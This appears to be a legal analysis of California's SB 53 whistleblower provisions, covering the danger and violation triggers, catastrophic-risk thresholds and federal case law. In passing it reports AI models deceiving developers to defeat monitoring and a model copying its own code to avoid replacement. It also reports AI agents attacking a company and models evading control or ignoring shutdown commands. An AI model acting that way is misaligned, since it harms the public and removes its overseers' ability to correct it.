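# The "specific and substantial danger" test in California's frontier AI whistleblower law

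## The two grounds on which a report is protected

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) regulates frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. State Senator Scott Wiener was its main author, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year count as large and have further duties. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, though later models have probably raised that number.

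Most of the act, in Chapter 25.1 of the Business and Professions Code, covers what developers must publish and report. A shorter part, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, covers people inside the companies who see something wrong. The state needs this second part because it relies on companies' own accounts of their safety work and must have some way to learn when those accounts are false or incomplete. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the Legislature called whistleblower protections one of the "key instruments to increase transparency".

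### What section 1107.1(a) forbids

The central rule is section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code, quoted here from the version that FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives as current from January 1, 2026. A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a "covered employee" from disclosing certain information to certain recipients. The developer also may not retaliate against the employee for disclosing it. Both prohibitions apply only if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things.

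For a report to be protected, the employee must believe one of two things, and a reasonable person with the same facts must be able to believe it too. The first, the danger trigger, is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The second, the violation trigger, is that the developer has violated Chapter 25.1.

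The violation trigger has no threshold of harm. For example, Chapter 25.1 requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish the languages the model supports. If the developer leaves them out, a covered employee can report the violation even though it endangers nobody. The danger trigger does not require a breach of law. Suppose a developer has published its safety protocols, follows them exactly and files every report on time, but an employee concludes that the protocols allow tests of a hacking-capable model in an environment the model could escape. There may be no violation, but the employee can still report the danger if it is specific and substantial and the possible damage is large enough.

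The violation trigger is also narrower than it may look, because it covers only violations of Chapter 25.1. For instance, Section 1107.1 itself requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, and a developer that never does so violates the Labor Code but not Chapter 25.1. An employee who wants to report the missing notice must rely on California's older whistleblower statute for protection.

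An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report more likely than not contributed to the firing or demotion, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court may award attorney's fees and order the developer to stop retaliating while the case is pending. These protections apply only if the report met one of the two grounds, so a developer's lawyers have good reason to contest that first.

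### Who may report, and to whom

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four such incidents: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that leads to death, injury or property loss; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model causing death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is uncertain how many people this covers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, since stolen weights can cause property loss, while a narrow one could cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk. The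 act tells courts to construe it liberally, which supports the broad reading. The drafting history supports the narrow one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version that protected both employees and contractors, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. But a legislature can drop contractors and still mean "responsible" in its ordinary sense, which easily covers an engineer whose job is to guard model weights. Contractors, who do much of the industry's adversarial testing, have no protection under the section unless a court treats them as employees.

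The report must also go to one of the four recipients named in section 1107.1(a): the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* asked whether "Attorney General" means California's or that of the United States. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a practice guide for lawyers, takes it to be California's, which is much the better reading. Chapter 25.1 directs the Attorney General to send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed, which makes sense only for a state officer. The distinction makes little difference, though, since the US Attorney General would qualify as a federal authority.

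The act does not define "federal authority", and both Tech Policy Press and the Institute doubt whether it includes a member of Congress. An employee could argue that "authority" is a broader word than "agency" and that a law meant to inform government should not exclude the people who write federal law. The developer would answer that a single legislator has no power to act on a report, and that the term follows "Attorney General" in the list, which suggests an office that does. Reporting to an executive agency would be safer, although, as the Institute points out, no federal body has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk.

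The list of recipients omits journalists and the public, so an employee who publishes a warning has no protection under section 1107.1, however grave the danger. The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which is odd because developers must report their critical safety incidents to that office and members of the public may report them there too. The section therefore does not protect a covered employee who reports a danger only to that office if the danger involves no violation of law.

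Inside the company, a colleague who receives the report must also be a covered employee. A company lawyer or personnel investigator may have full authority to investigate and still not be "responsible for" the risk of critical safety incidents. Telling one's manager avoids this problem. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, open to covered employees who believe in good faith that a trigger applies, which is a looser condition than reasonable cause.

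Covered employees may report externally through the state Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Institute criticizes the external channels for having no anonymity or confidentiality requirement. That is largely right, but the act exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and directs the Attorney General to leave information that would compromise the employees' confidentiality out of the yearly summary. The Attorney General may still share the reports themselves with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

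### Which confidentiality agreements the triggers rule out

The same clause bans both retaliation and restrictive rules and contracts, so the two triggers also determine which confidentiality agreements a developer may use. For example, an agreement might forbid a safety researcher to discuss unreleased models with anyone outside the company. The developer would break section 1107.1(a) by invoking this agreement to stop a report to the Attorney General about a danger that meets the test, but not by invoking it to stop a newspaper interview, since a newspaper is not a listed recipient. If the danger falls short of the catastrophic threshold, section 1107.1(a) does not protect even a report to the Attorney General, unless the information shows a violation of Chapter 25.1.

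No court has decided whether a blanket agreement is unlawful from the day it is signed or only when a developer uses it to block a protected report. The verbs "make", "adopt" and "enter into" suggest that it is unlawful from signing, since an agreement with no exception for protected reports prevents them in advance, and few employees will test it. A developer could reply that the clause applies only "if the covered employee has reasonable cause to believe" something, which nobody can have without any information. On that reading, "enter into" would still matter for severance agreements, which companies offer to people who already know a lot. The first reading seems stronger, if only because courts considering an injunction must weigh the chilling effect on other covered employees. Given the uncertainty, a prudent developer will write an exception for protected reports into its contracts.

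Section 1107.1(b) separately bans contracts that prevent a covered employee from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute. This fills a gap in section 1102.5(a), which forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that blocks such disclosures but does not mention contracts. Subdivision (b) uses only the verb "enter into", so it arguably does not reach contracts signed before 2026. Subdivision (a) also covers enforcement, so it applies to older agreements. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal entity.

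### What section 1102.5 leaves out

Section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry, whatever their job. As quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, the statute requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the report reveals "a violation of state or federal statute", or a breach of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The employee can report to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or another employee with authority to investigate. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, the statute also protects people whom the employer suspects of reporting and people who refuse to take part in an illegal act, and employers who violate it face a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.

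Section 1102.5 does not protect a report of a danger that breaks no law. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a page by an employment firm, incorrectly describes the section as covering reports of a threat to public health or safety. Neither the text of subdivision (a) nor the state's own summary contains such a ground. Other states do have one. The Institute notes that New York protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and argues that the gap in California's law mattered especially in AI, where new risks often violate no clear rule.

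A lawsuit described by BAM Law shows what an employee has to do without a danger ground. Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings, because he had warned that its chatbot Grok lacked safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and weapons-related outputs. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that, according to the complaint, Kim had told executives that deploying Grok without guardrails "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts by the chatbot. The complaint probably emphasizes illegality because a warning that a model could help someone build a weapon describes a danger, and under section 1102.5 a lawyer must tie that warning to a statute or regulation. Kim also alleges an attempt to bypass European Union safety rules, which fits the section poorly because it lists only federal,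 state and local law.

The weapons warning would not have needed this translation under the danger trigger, but the trigger would not have helped the complaints about discrimination and misinformation. Kim would also have had to be a covered employee, and it is not obvious that leading the development of research tools made Kim responsible for critical safety incidents.

Section 1107.1(j) of SB 53 preserves section 1102.5 for everyone, expressly including employees outside the "covered employee" definition who report violations of the act. Any engineer, recruiter or accountant at a frontier developer can therefore report a breach of Chapter 25.1 to a government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, and claim protection under section 1102.5. The violation trigger overlaps heavily with these existing rights. SB 53's real addition is the danger trigger, which protects only covered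 employees.

The older statute, section 1102.5, is broader in some respects. Section 1107.1 protects an employee who discloses a danger, but does not mention one who refuses to work on the dangerous project or whom the company only suspects of reporting. Section 1102.5 also applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", words that section 1107.1(a) lacks. A developer might therefore argue that a safety researcher who flags a hazard to a manager is simply doing the job and has made no protected disclosure. The omission gives that argument some basis, but it should fail, because section 1107.1 defines covered employees by that same job and lists managers among the recipients of protected disclosures. The developer's reading would leave internal reports with almost no protection.

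### Court rulings and official guidance so far

As of mid-November 2026, there is no known court decision interpreting section 1107.1, no known complaint under it, and no published guidance from the Attorney General on what the triggers mean. Kim's case, filed in Santa Clara County on June 9, 2026, comes closest to testing the section, but xAI dismissed him more than three months before the section took effect. In July 2026, the Labor Commissioner's published list of the California retaliation laws the office enforces still did not include section 1107.1. The Commissioner may nevertheless have power over such cases, because the section refers to administrative proceedings.

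Two lawsuits filed against AI companies that November rest on other laws. On November 12, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on that law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Four days later, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on the company Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law in its caption. Neither lawsuit is a retaliation case, so they are unlikely to produce a ruling on who counts as a protected whistleblower.

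Bonta's suit bears on one weakness of the danger trigger. The Institute had objected that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a report when nobody has broken the law. Public nuisance may supply one, because the claim depends on harm to a community or a considerable number of people and does not require a breach of SB 53. If the court accepts it, the Attorney General could act on a report of a lawful danger. Bonta's office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. An OpenAI employee who does so is reporting to a listed recipient, but to be protected must still either be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that one of the triggers applies or rely on section 1102.5.

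From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports it has reviewed. This publication may give the first official indication of how often employees use the danger trigger, though the act does not require a breakdown by trigger. It does not have to cover reports that went only to a manager or a federal agency.

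## What the law counts as a catastrophic risk

An employee who relies on the danger trigger must connect the danger to a "catastrophic risk", as defined in California's Labor Code section 1107. Besides setting thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the definition requires that the risk come from something a frontier developer does with a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set, like those behind popular chatbots. The harm must also arise from an incident in which a foundation model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

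The developer's activity can be "development, storage, use, or deployment", which covers a model's whole life. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, because a break-in by its own models that July had fallen outside the act's disclosure rules (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). The definition of catastrophic risk already covers such models, since training is part of development. It also covers storage, so a developer that keeps a dangerous model's weights on a poorly secured server creates a risk even if nobody is using the model.

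Because the definition concerns a risk, the harm need not have happened yet. Winshell's comparison of whistleblower laws lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs, which confuses catastrophic risks with critical safety incidents. Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but they determine which employees the section covers, not which dangers those employees may report.

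### Foreseeable and material

The Labor Code does not define "foreseeable". An employee would argue that a risk is foreseeable if a careful developer could anticipate that kind of harm. The developer might answer that the employee must also show how the developer's own activity could foreseeably lead to that harm. In the act's findings, which GovBuddy reproduces, the Legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as concerns, so a developer can hardly call those kinds of harm unforeseeable. The employee still needs some evidence about the particular model, such as test results.

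"Material" is harder to interpret, and the Labor Code does not define it either. One possible guide is US securities law, which forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) concerned a company that had publicly denied it was in merger talks. Investors who sold their shares before the merger announcement sued, saying the denials had lowered the price they received. The Court rejected a rule that merger talks became material only once the parties had agreed on price and structure. It held that materiality depended on how probable the merger was and how significant it would be to the company. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, a summary of the case, describes this as multiplying probability by magnitude.

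Suppose a developer's tests suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 100,000 people. Multiplying the probability by the death toll gives 100 expected deaths. A 1 in 10 chance of an attack that kills 60 people gives only 6. The securities test would therefore give more weight to the pathogen, although it is a hundred times less likely. The test would help employees a great deal, because they would not have to show that a catastrophe is likely, and the worst AI accidents and attacks usually look improbable.

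The materiality test from securities law fits SB 53 badly in some respects. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Securities Misrepresentations or Omissions Materiality*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. SB 53 has no equivalent of the investor, so a court would have to choose one, perhaps a reasonable regulator or a reasonable member of the public. The choice could change the outcome, because a regulator used to weighing risks against benefits might tolerate a 1 in 10,000 risk that would be unacceptable to someone living near a target.

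Securities law also lets probability and magnitude trade off freely, while SB 53 fixes a minimum magnitude. A near-certain loss of 40 lives has a higher expected toll than a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, but only the second can be a catastrophic risk. Multiplying probability by magnitude therefore only works above the minimum. A minimum does not make all the harms above it equal, so a developer would not be very convincing if it argued that the minimum already deals with magnitude and leaves "material" to measure probability alone. On that view, a remote chance of a million deaths is no more material than an equally remote chance of 51. But a court that only multiplied would have to treat almost any extinction scenario as material, since a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth comes to 8,000 expected deaths. It would probably rely on "foreseeable" to exclude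 the more speculative scenarios.

There is also less evidence about probability for AI catastrophes than for mergers. Companies merge often and merger talks leave records, but AI catastrophes have no comparable history, so an employee may have only a few alarming test results. In a later Supreme Court case, *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano*, a drug manufacturer argued that materiality should depend on whether reports of adverse events showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The Court rejected that rule, according to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test For Federal Securities Law Claims* (2011). By analogy, a safety researcher would not have to wait for a large sample before reporting. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, jurors also judge materiality by the circumstances at the time. A court could do the same under SB 53, so that an employee would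 not lose protection merely because the danger never materialized.

No court has said whether the securities test applies to section 1107. A simpler reading is that "material" means real and more than trivial. The two readings lead to the same result in most cases and differ mainly when a harm would be very large but is very unlikely.

### Counting the dead, the injured and the money

The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. A criminal's choice to use the model does not always break the causal connection, because the definition expressly includes help with weapons, and someone other than the model normally decides to build and use a weapon. The word "materially" excludes minor help. For example, a chatbot that books flights for a group that already has a working pathogen does not materially contribute to the group's attack.

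The Institute for Law & AI objects that, under this wording, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report to the government. A risk of exactly 50 deaths is also excluded, because the threshold is "more than 50." If an employee discovers that a model would help someone make a toxic gas, and the only plausible target is a remote building where 49 people work, the risk is not catastrophic because at most 49 people could be killed or injured.

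Estimates of a death toll are rarely exact. If an employee's best guess is 49 deaths but the toll could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 300, there is a substantial chance of more than 50 deaths, which may itself be a foreseeable and material risk. Serious injuries also count, and an attack that kills 49 people will usually injure others. The Labor Code has a single number for deaths and serious injuries, so the natural reading is that 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries meet the threshold, though a developer could argue that the law requires more than 50 of one or the other.

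"49 expected deaths" can also mean an average. A 1 percent chance of 4,900 deaths has an expected toll of 49 but still exceeds the threshold, because the threshold applies to the size of the harm if it happens. The employee must then show only that a 1 percent chance is material. Harm to people and financial damage are counted separately, so a risk of 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold.

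Whether a financial loss counts depends heavily on the meaning of "property". Chapter 25.1 defines the word as "tangible or intangible property", but the Labor Code does not define it. Suppose a model could break into a drug company and steal formulas worth $2 billion without damaging any equipment. An employee would have the better argument that the stolen formulas count as property. Under section 1107.2, a loss in the value of equity does not count as property damage or loss. Shares are intangible, so this exclusion would be pointless if "property" covered only physical things. A developer could respond that the Legislature deliberately left intangible property out of the Labor Code, since section 1107 borrows three other definitions from Chapter 25.1 by cross-reference but not this one.

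It is less clear whether lost income counts. If an autonomous attack stopped a manufacturer's production for a month and cost it $1.5 billion in sales, but the manufacturer then recovered all its data, the developer could argue that lost sales are not damage to property. The drafting history gives this some support. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, at one point describes the harm as damage to "rights in money or property", a phrase that does not appear in the enacted text. An employee would be safer counting the cost of replacing destroyed data and equipment, and any ransom paid, since money that a company hands over is property it has lost.

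The equity rule excludes a fall in a company's market value, which might otherwise be the easiest figure to find. If the same attack cut $5 billion from the manufacturer's market value but destroyed only $200 million of equipment and data, the $5 billion would not count. The rule affects only whether a harm is large enough, not a whistleblower's damages, although Winshell described it as limiting what a whistleblower could sue to recover after a disclosure lowered the share price. Because the rule covers only a fall in value, if a model stole $2 billion worth of shares, the owner would have a good argument that this is a loss of property like any other theft.

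### A single incident

The deaths or damage must arise from "a single incident". The Institute points out that a model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times, with perhaps no incident large enough on its own. For example, suppose a model will help with poisons, and an employee expects 30 unrelated users to carry out one attack each over a year, each killing about 10 people. The total is about 300 deaths, but no attack comes close to 50. The danger trigger does not protect the employee unless there is also a material risk that one user will carry out a much larger attack.

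The Labor Code does not define "incident", which matters when one model causes deaths in several places. Suppose a model, acting alone, attacks 30 hospitals in a week, and 10 patients die in each. A developer would count 30 incidents, one for each hospital, while the employee would count one, because one model carried out a single campaign. The employee's reading fits the statutory text better, because the harm must arise from an incident "involving a foundation model doing" one of the listed things. The incident is therefore the model's conduct, and the deaths at each hospital are its consequences. By the same reasoning, the release of one pathogen is a single incident even if it kills people in many countries over many months.

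This reading could also make the rule much less restrictive when a model evades its developer's control. If the model later causes dozens of small disasters, an employee can argue that all of them arise from the escape. The developer would reply that each disaster is its own incident and that an escape alone harms nobody. No court has considered the question.

### Weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control

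Even an enormous harm does not count if it happens in a way the definition does not list. According to the committee's analysis, the list follows a recommendation by an expert group convened by the Governor. The group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI models add to what earlier technologies already made possible. The committee reasoned that each listed form of conduct once required expert knowledge. A search engine could point someone toward information about deadly pathogens, but an advanced model can combine that information and guide the person through making one.

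This explanation is the best guide to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. An employee could read the phrase to cover any help that lets a novice do what previously required an expert, while a developer could argue that the help must be as good as a real expert's in every important respect. The committee's reasoning favors the employee because it concerns the barrier that the model removes. Under either reading, the weapon must be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Excellent instructions for a truck bomb that could kill 200 people would not count, because ordinary explosives are not on the list.

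A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense, counts only if a model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Institute concludes that the definition excludes attacks directed by a human, however large. That is clearly true when a hacker uses a model as a tool, picks each target and approves each step. Such an attack could do $5 billion in damage and not count, even though close supervision by a skilled criminal might make it more destructive.

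But suppose the hacker types one instruction, "shut down every port on this list", and leaves the model to work alone for three days. The Institute's conclusion seems too broad for this case. Giving an order is different from overseeing how someone carries it out, and the word "meaningful" suggests that a small amount of human involvement does not matter. The committee also described the concern as models that operate with "minimal or no human prompting", and the Legislature's findings refer to malicious uses as well as malfunctions. A developer would answer that being able to watch and stop the model at any time is a form of supervision, and that the Legislature would have used a simpler phrase if it had meant to cover all AI-enabled hacking. An employee with evidence that a model can complete a large attack from one instruction probably has a good but not certain argument.

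The clearest gap in the definition is a power grid failure caused by a model's mistake. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, used the example of a model that mismanages an electricity network in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, its comment on an early draft of the bill. Suppose a grid operator lets a model balance supply and demand, and an employee of the developer discovers that in very cold weather the model will probably make an error that blacks out several cities. Two hundred people could freeze to death. The model is not helping with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack, and its error is unlikely to count as murder or assault if a human made it, because an honest mistake is neither crime.

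That leaves "evading the control" of the developer or user. The developer has the stronger reading, which is that "evading" means getting around control, and a model can fail badly while remaining under control. The employee could argue that nobody controls a model that behaves in ways its operators do not want. But the committee's analysis distinguishes malfunctions from evasion of human oversight, and its examples of evasion include a model that copied its own code to avoid replacement. The result changes if the grid model ignores a shutdown command or locks its operators out. The operator is a "user", so the model need not escape the control of the company that built it. An employee who can document this behavior in tests is in a much better position than one who can show only that the model makes dangerous mistakes.

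### What the exclusions remove

Section 1107 does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that a model outputs and the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a textbook's description of a nerve agent adds no catastrophic risk. A model that combines scattered papers into a working procedure and helps the user fix mistakes probably does, because the public sources do not offer the material in a similar form. A developer cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer, because the other source cannot be a foundation model. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply when a model carries out an attack itself.

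The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." Sophie Luskin objected in Tech Policy Press that lawful activity can still be dangerous, citing nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful and harmed people's health. An employee who believes that a military agency's lawful use of a model endangers thousands of people cannot rely on the danger trigger. The exclusion is harder to apply when an agency lawfully uses a model that tends to evade control wherever it runs. The developer can say that the risk comes from federal activity, and the employee can answer that it comes from how the developer built the model and would exist with any customer. The employee should usually win if private customers face the same risk, but the outcome is less clear if the agency is the only user.

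The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. But it may stop an employee from attributing an industrial control system's failure to a chatbot merely because the system includes one that answers questions about the manual.

### Smaller models and the two definitions

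Chapter 25.1 defines catastrophic risk separately, in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code. Its definition is almost identical to the Labor Code's, but uses "frontier model" where the Labor Code uses "foundation model". A frontier model is a foundation model above the 10^26 threshold, so the Labor Code's definition also covers many smaller models.

Suppose a frontier developer also makes a compact model, trained with 10^25 operations, that runs on a laptop. A safety researcher finds that it gives expert-level help in making a nerve agent. The model is not a frontier model, so the developer does not have to cover it in its published safety framework or release a transparency report about it. Chapter 25.1 only encourages the developer to report incidents involving the model. Even the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, because of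 how Chapter 25.1 defines that risk. The developer can therefore stay silent about the nerve agent problem without violating Chapter 25.1, so the researcher cannot rely on the violation trigger. The researcher can use the danger trigger, but only as a covered employee. A colleague in marketing who learned the same facts would need to find some other law that the company had broken.

The developer would probably call the difference a drafting mistake. Its best evidence is the committee's analysis, which lists "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the late amendments that narrowed the bill. The act's findings also state that foundation models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future" and that more legislation may be needed then. That suggests the Legislature had not yet dealt with those models.

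The employee can answer that the words are clear and that the Legislature knew the difference between foundation models and frontier models. Section 1107 expressly adopts Chapter 25.1's definition of "foundation model", and its chapter of the Labor Code is titled "Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models". Chapter 25.1 also refers in one place to foundation models that are not frontier models. Using the broader term for whistleblowers makes practical sense too, because writing safety reports for every small model would be expensive, while a developer can easily avoid punishing an employee who warns about one. A court would probably follow the text, especially since the act requires a liberal construction.

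The Labor Code's wider term, "foundation model," also matters in less obvious cases. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations, but the model itself may not count as a frontier model until it passes that threshold. Under the Labor Code, an employee who sees dangerous behavior halfway through training does not have to show that the model has passed the threshold. The foundation model does not have to be the developer's own, so the term covers another company's model that a frontier developer runs on its servers. The wording avoids a question about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Chapter 25.1 adds the computing used for later modifications to the computing used for the original model, but it does not clearly settle whether the large model's total counts toward the distilled model's.

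The Labor Code still limits protection in two ways. The employer must be a frontier developer, so someone at a small company with an equally dangerous model has no protection under the section. And a foundation model must be general in its training, output and uses, which excludes specialized systems. The AI Whistleblower Initiative criticized the draft for leaving out specialized biology models. The committee's analysis illustrated the danger of chemical weapons with a drug-design system that researchers altered in 2022 to seek toxic molecules. Within six hours, it produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A system built only to design drugs would almost certainly not be a foundation model, so the danger trigger would not cover a warning about it.

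### The dispute over the thresholds

The Institute calls the definition a high bar that is difficult to calculate, and worries that it will discourage people from reporting. AI risks are new and uncertain, and an engineer who notices a problem often cannot tell how many people it could harm. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an earlier version of the bill, told Winshell that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball". The AI Whistleblower Initiative made the same point about the early draft, which had a threshold of 100 deaths. It observed that something that ends in catastrophe may at first "just look odd", and asked what would happen to an employee who had reason to expect $500 million in damage instead of $1 billion. Luskin considers the numbers arbitrary and expects companies to use each qualification in court to narrow the law.

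Rosenberg's complaint is exaggerated, because an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the risk exists and does not have to prove how much damage will follow. The death threshold is also less of an obstacle than it appears, because an engineered pathogen might kill nobody or a million people, and few people could honestly say that its toll would stay below 50. The $1 billion threshold matters more. Many cyberattacks would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and injure few people, and in those cases an employee has to estimate whether the damage might pass $1 billion. SB 1047 would have set its damage threshold at $500 million.

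Luskin contrasts SB 53 with the Dodd-Frank Act, the federal financial reform law, which protects whistleblowers from retaliation without any monetary threshold. The comparison is not quite fair, because Dodd-Frank protects people who report violations of securities law, and SB 53 has no monetary threshold for reports of violations either. The Institute makes a better comparison with New York's law, which protects reports of a significant danger to even one person.

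One defense of a high threshold is that it reserves the state's attention for the gravest risks. An Attorney General's office with few AI specialists could do little with hundreds of reports about minor problems. The AI Whistleblower Initiative accepted this aim as legitimate, but estimated that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people are in a position to make such reports. It also argued that refraining from retaliation places little burden on companies. These are good answers, particularly because the final act protects fewer people than the draft did. Its limit to covered employees already addresses much of any concern about volume.

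Companies also worried about trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told Winshell that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies. He said the sponsors took seriously developers' fear that whistleblowers would drag them "in public or in private". This concern is a better reason to limit who may receive reports than to exclude a risk of 40 deaths. The act's short list of recipients and its public records exemption already limit the exposure, and the Attorney General must consider trade secrets before sharing a report. A lower threshold would send more secrets to the Attorney General and to managers, but managers can usually see them already.

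The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the committee that "specific and substantial danger" and "catastrophic risk" were inherently subjective, and that companies needed a bright line. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are bright lines, but how probable the harm must be remains uncertain. The Legislature could remove that uncertainty with a number only by setting a minimum probability, which employees would find even harder to calculate.

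The best defense of the definition is that employees can also report breaches of Chapter 25.1, which does not require them to estimate any deaths. The Institute considers this wider range of reportable issues the major success of the whistleblower provisions. Large developers must comply with their own safety frameworks, so if one skips a weapons test that its framework requires, an employee can report the omission without knowing how dangerous the model is. But this helps only where the developer has a duty or has made a promise. It does not help the researcher with the compact model, and it may not help the employee worried about the power grid, since a framework need only address catastrophic risks and a grid failure may not be one. Halving the thresholds would not help the grid employee either, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative's proposal would, because it would add a general category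 for any risk that meets the damage threshold, whatever the model does to cause it.

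## What "specific and substantial danger" means in comparable whistleblower laws

SB 53 does not define "specific and substantial danger", but courts have interpreted a nearly identical phrase for decades. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects US government employees who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" (5 U.S.C. section 2302(b)(8)). Lawyers on both sides of an SB 53 case will probably start with the federal decisions, which generally favor an employee who points to a particular defect over one who warns of a much larger harm in general terms.

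### The 1978 examples

The federal wording goes back to the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, in which Congress let federal employees report violations of law and also some wrongs that might be legal, such as abuse of authority and dangers to the public. A Senate committee wrote in its report that it wanted to protect only disclosures of dangers "which are both substantial and specific". For example, it would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency is not doing enough to protect the environment.

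The two examples differ in how specific they are. The engineer identifies a part and what is wrong with it, so somebody can check. The EPA employee's complaint is more general, even though it may well describe the larger harm, since pollution kills far more people than reactor accidents do. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, later described the excluded cases as those of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing.

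The engineer example also helps anyone reporting the risk of an unlikely catastrophe. A reactor with poor cooling may run for years without an accident, and the committee did not suggest that the engineer would have to show that a meltdown was probable or imminent. Some later decisions are hard to reconcile with the example.

### The Chambers factors

Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols federal parkland and parkways around Washington, D.C. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force. Chambers told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staff member that understaffing was putting the public at risk. Her supervisor placed her on leave three days after the Post article appeared, and the Interior Department fired her in July 2004.

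Chambers claimed retaliation, and the Board ruled against her in 2006. It reasoned that people can reasonably disagree about police budgets, and that an objection to a policy counts as whistleblowing only if the policy is wrong beyond reasonable debate. Chambers appealed to the Federal Circuit, which reviews most of the Board's decisions. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the court held that the Board had used the wrong test, one that belonged to "gross mismanagement", a separate ground in the statute. A budget decision can be a matter of policy and still endanger people, and an employee who discloses the danger does not lose protection by also disagreeing with the policy.

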